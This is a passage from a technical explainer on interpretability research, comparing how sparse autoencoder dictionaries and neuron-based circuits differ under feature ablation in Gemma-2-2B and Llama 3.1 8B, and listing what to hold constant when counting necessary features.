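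Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a study from July 2026, give an idea of how much dictionaries can differ. They compared three sparse autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each had about 65,000 features, but they used different methods to keep most of them inactive. (The methods are called ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK.)

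The prompts came from four tasks. In the copying task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word sequence and repeat the word that followed it. The labeling task gave arbitrary labels to sets of words, the rule task used rules about made-up categories, and the fourth was translation. For each task and dictionary, the researchers selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts, with a similar requirement within each family of related prompts. They then ablated the selected features together. Without ablation, the model got every test prompt right.

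| Task | ReLU: features removed | ReLU: accuracy left | TopK: features removed | TopK: accuracy left | Matryoshka: features removed | Matryoshka: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 95.7% | 5 | 65.1% | 4 | 64.3% |
| Labeling | 25 | 76.5% | 9 | 18.4% | 14 | 19.9% |
| Rules | 78 | 71.3% | 22 | 47.1% | 20 | 17.9% |
| Translation | 27 | 89.9% | 14 | 72.9% | 16 | 66.0% |

Removing random sets of the same number of features, with similar activations, left average accuracy between 92% and 99%. The selected features therefore mattered in every case, but how much depended heavily on the dictionary. On the rule task, removing 78 ReLU features did much less damage than removing 20 Matryoshka features.

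The ReLU dictionary may spread the same information over more features, including some that aren't active often enough to be selected. Alternatively, the selected ReLU features may represent something less important. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Hoang and colleagues also warn that the results don't show that each feature is individually necessary.

A dictionary feature's effect also varies with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, from features associated with operations, such as copying. When they removed a single feature on many prompts, its effect on the logits rarely pointed in a consistent direction, and the effects of operation features were especially scattered. This makes sense for copying, because the feature supports a different word each time. Such a feature might be necessary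 on many prompts but affect a different pair of answers on each, so researchers need to define the rival answer separately for each prompt.

The difference in circuit size between dictionary features and neurons may be smaller than it used to seem. Marks and colleagues had found that suppressing a few features could do as much damage as suppressing hundreds of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same verb-agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of an MLP's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, which made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller.

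Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing their activations with averages removed nearly all of it. Much of the apparent difference between neurons and features therefore came from how researchers defined a neuron and ranked the candidates.

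*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built its circuits from the top 10% of scored units. For Gemma-2-2B, this gave an average of 226 features per feature circuit and 2,242 neurons per neuron circuit, with similar necessity. Arora and colleagues instead varied the size of each circuit to see how small it could be, so the two results answer different questions, although they seem to disagree. Neither shows how many of the units are necessary one at a time.

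### What to hold equal before comparing counts

If researchers want to know whether two prompts differ in how many features they need, they should first keep these parts of the test the same:

- the model and the dictionary
- the attribution method, the pruning threshold and the number of features tested
- the token position and the new activation, including any negative multiple
- whether attention and later features can respond
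- the way of choosing the rival, the treatment of ties and the numerical precision.

The margin is harder to keep the same, because it depends on the prompts researchers want to compare. They can select pairs of prompts with similar margins, but this may exclude the most interesting pairs. Or they can publish the original margin and how much it dropped when they suppressed each feature, so that others can see how the number of necessary features would change with a different margin.

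For example, suppose prompt X has the five features from the worked example and a margin of 2.5, while prompt Y has a margin of 1.0 and features worth 1.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. X has no necessary features and Y has one, so Y appears to depend more on single features. If X's margin were also 1.0, X would have three necessary features.

This recalculation assumes that each feature would have the same effect at a different margin. Self-repair, saturated attention or another nonlinear response could change those effects, so the result is a prediction that researchers should test on a version of prompt X with a smaller margin. The original counts are still correct as a measure of how many single suppressions flip the answer on the original prompts. The recalculated counts help explain why those numbers differ.

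Yavuz recommends that researchers who demonstrate a group's effect also report the original margin, the sizes of the subsets that flip the answer, and a control with activations from other relevant prompts. This information would have made it much easier to judge what the 18 Lion King neurons show.

Measurement error can also change a count, because a small error can move a feature across the margin. If every drop in the worked example could be wrong by 0.5 logits, the largest discrepancy in Yavuz's low-precision runs, the count at a margin of 1.0 could be anywhere from one to four. A difference of two or three necessary features between a single pair of prompts might then disappear in a higher-precision run of the same test.
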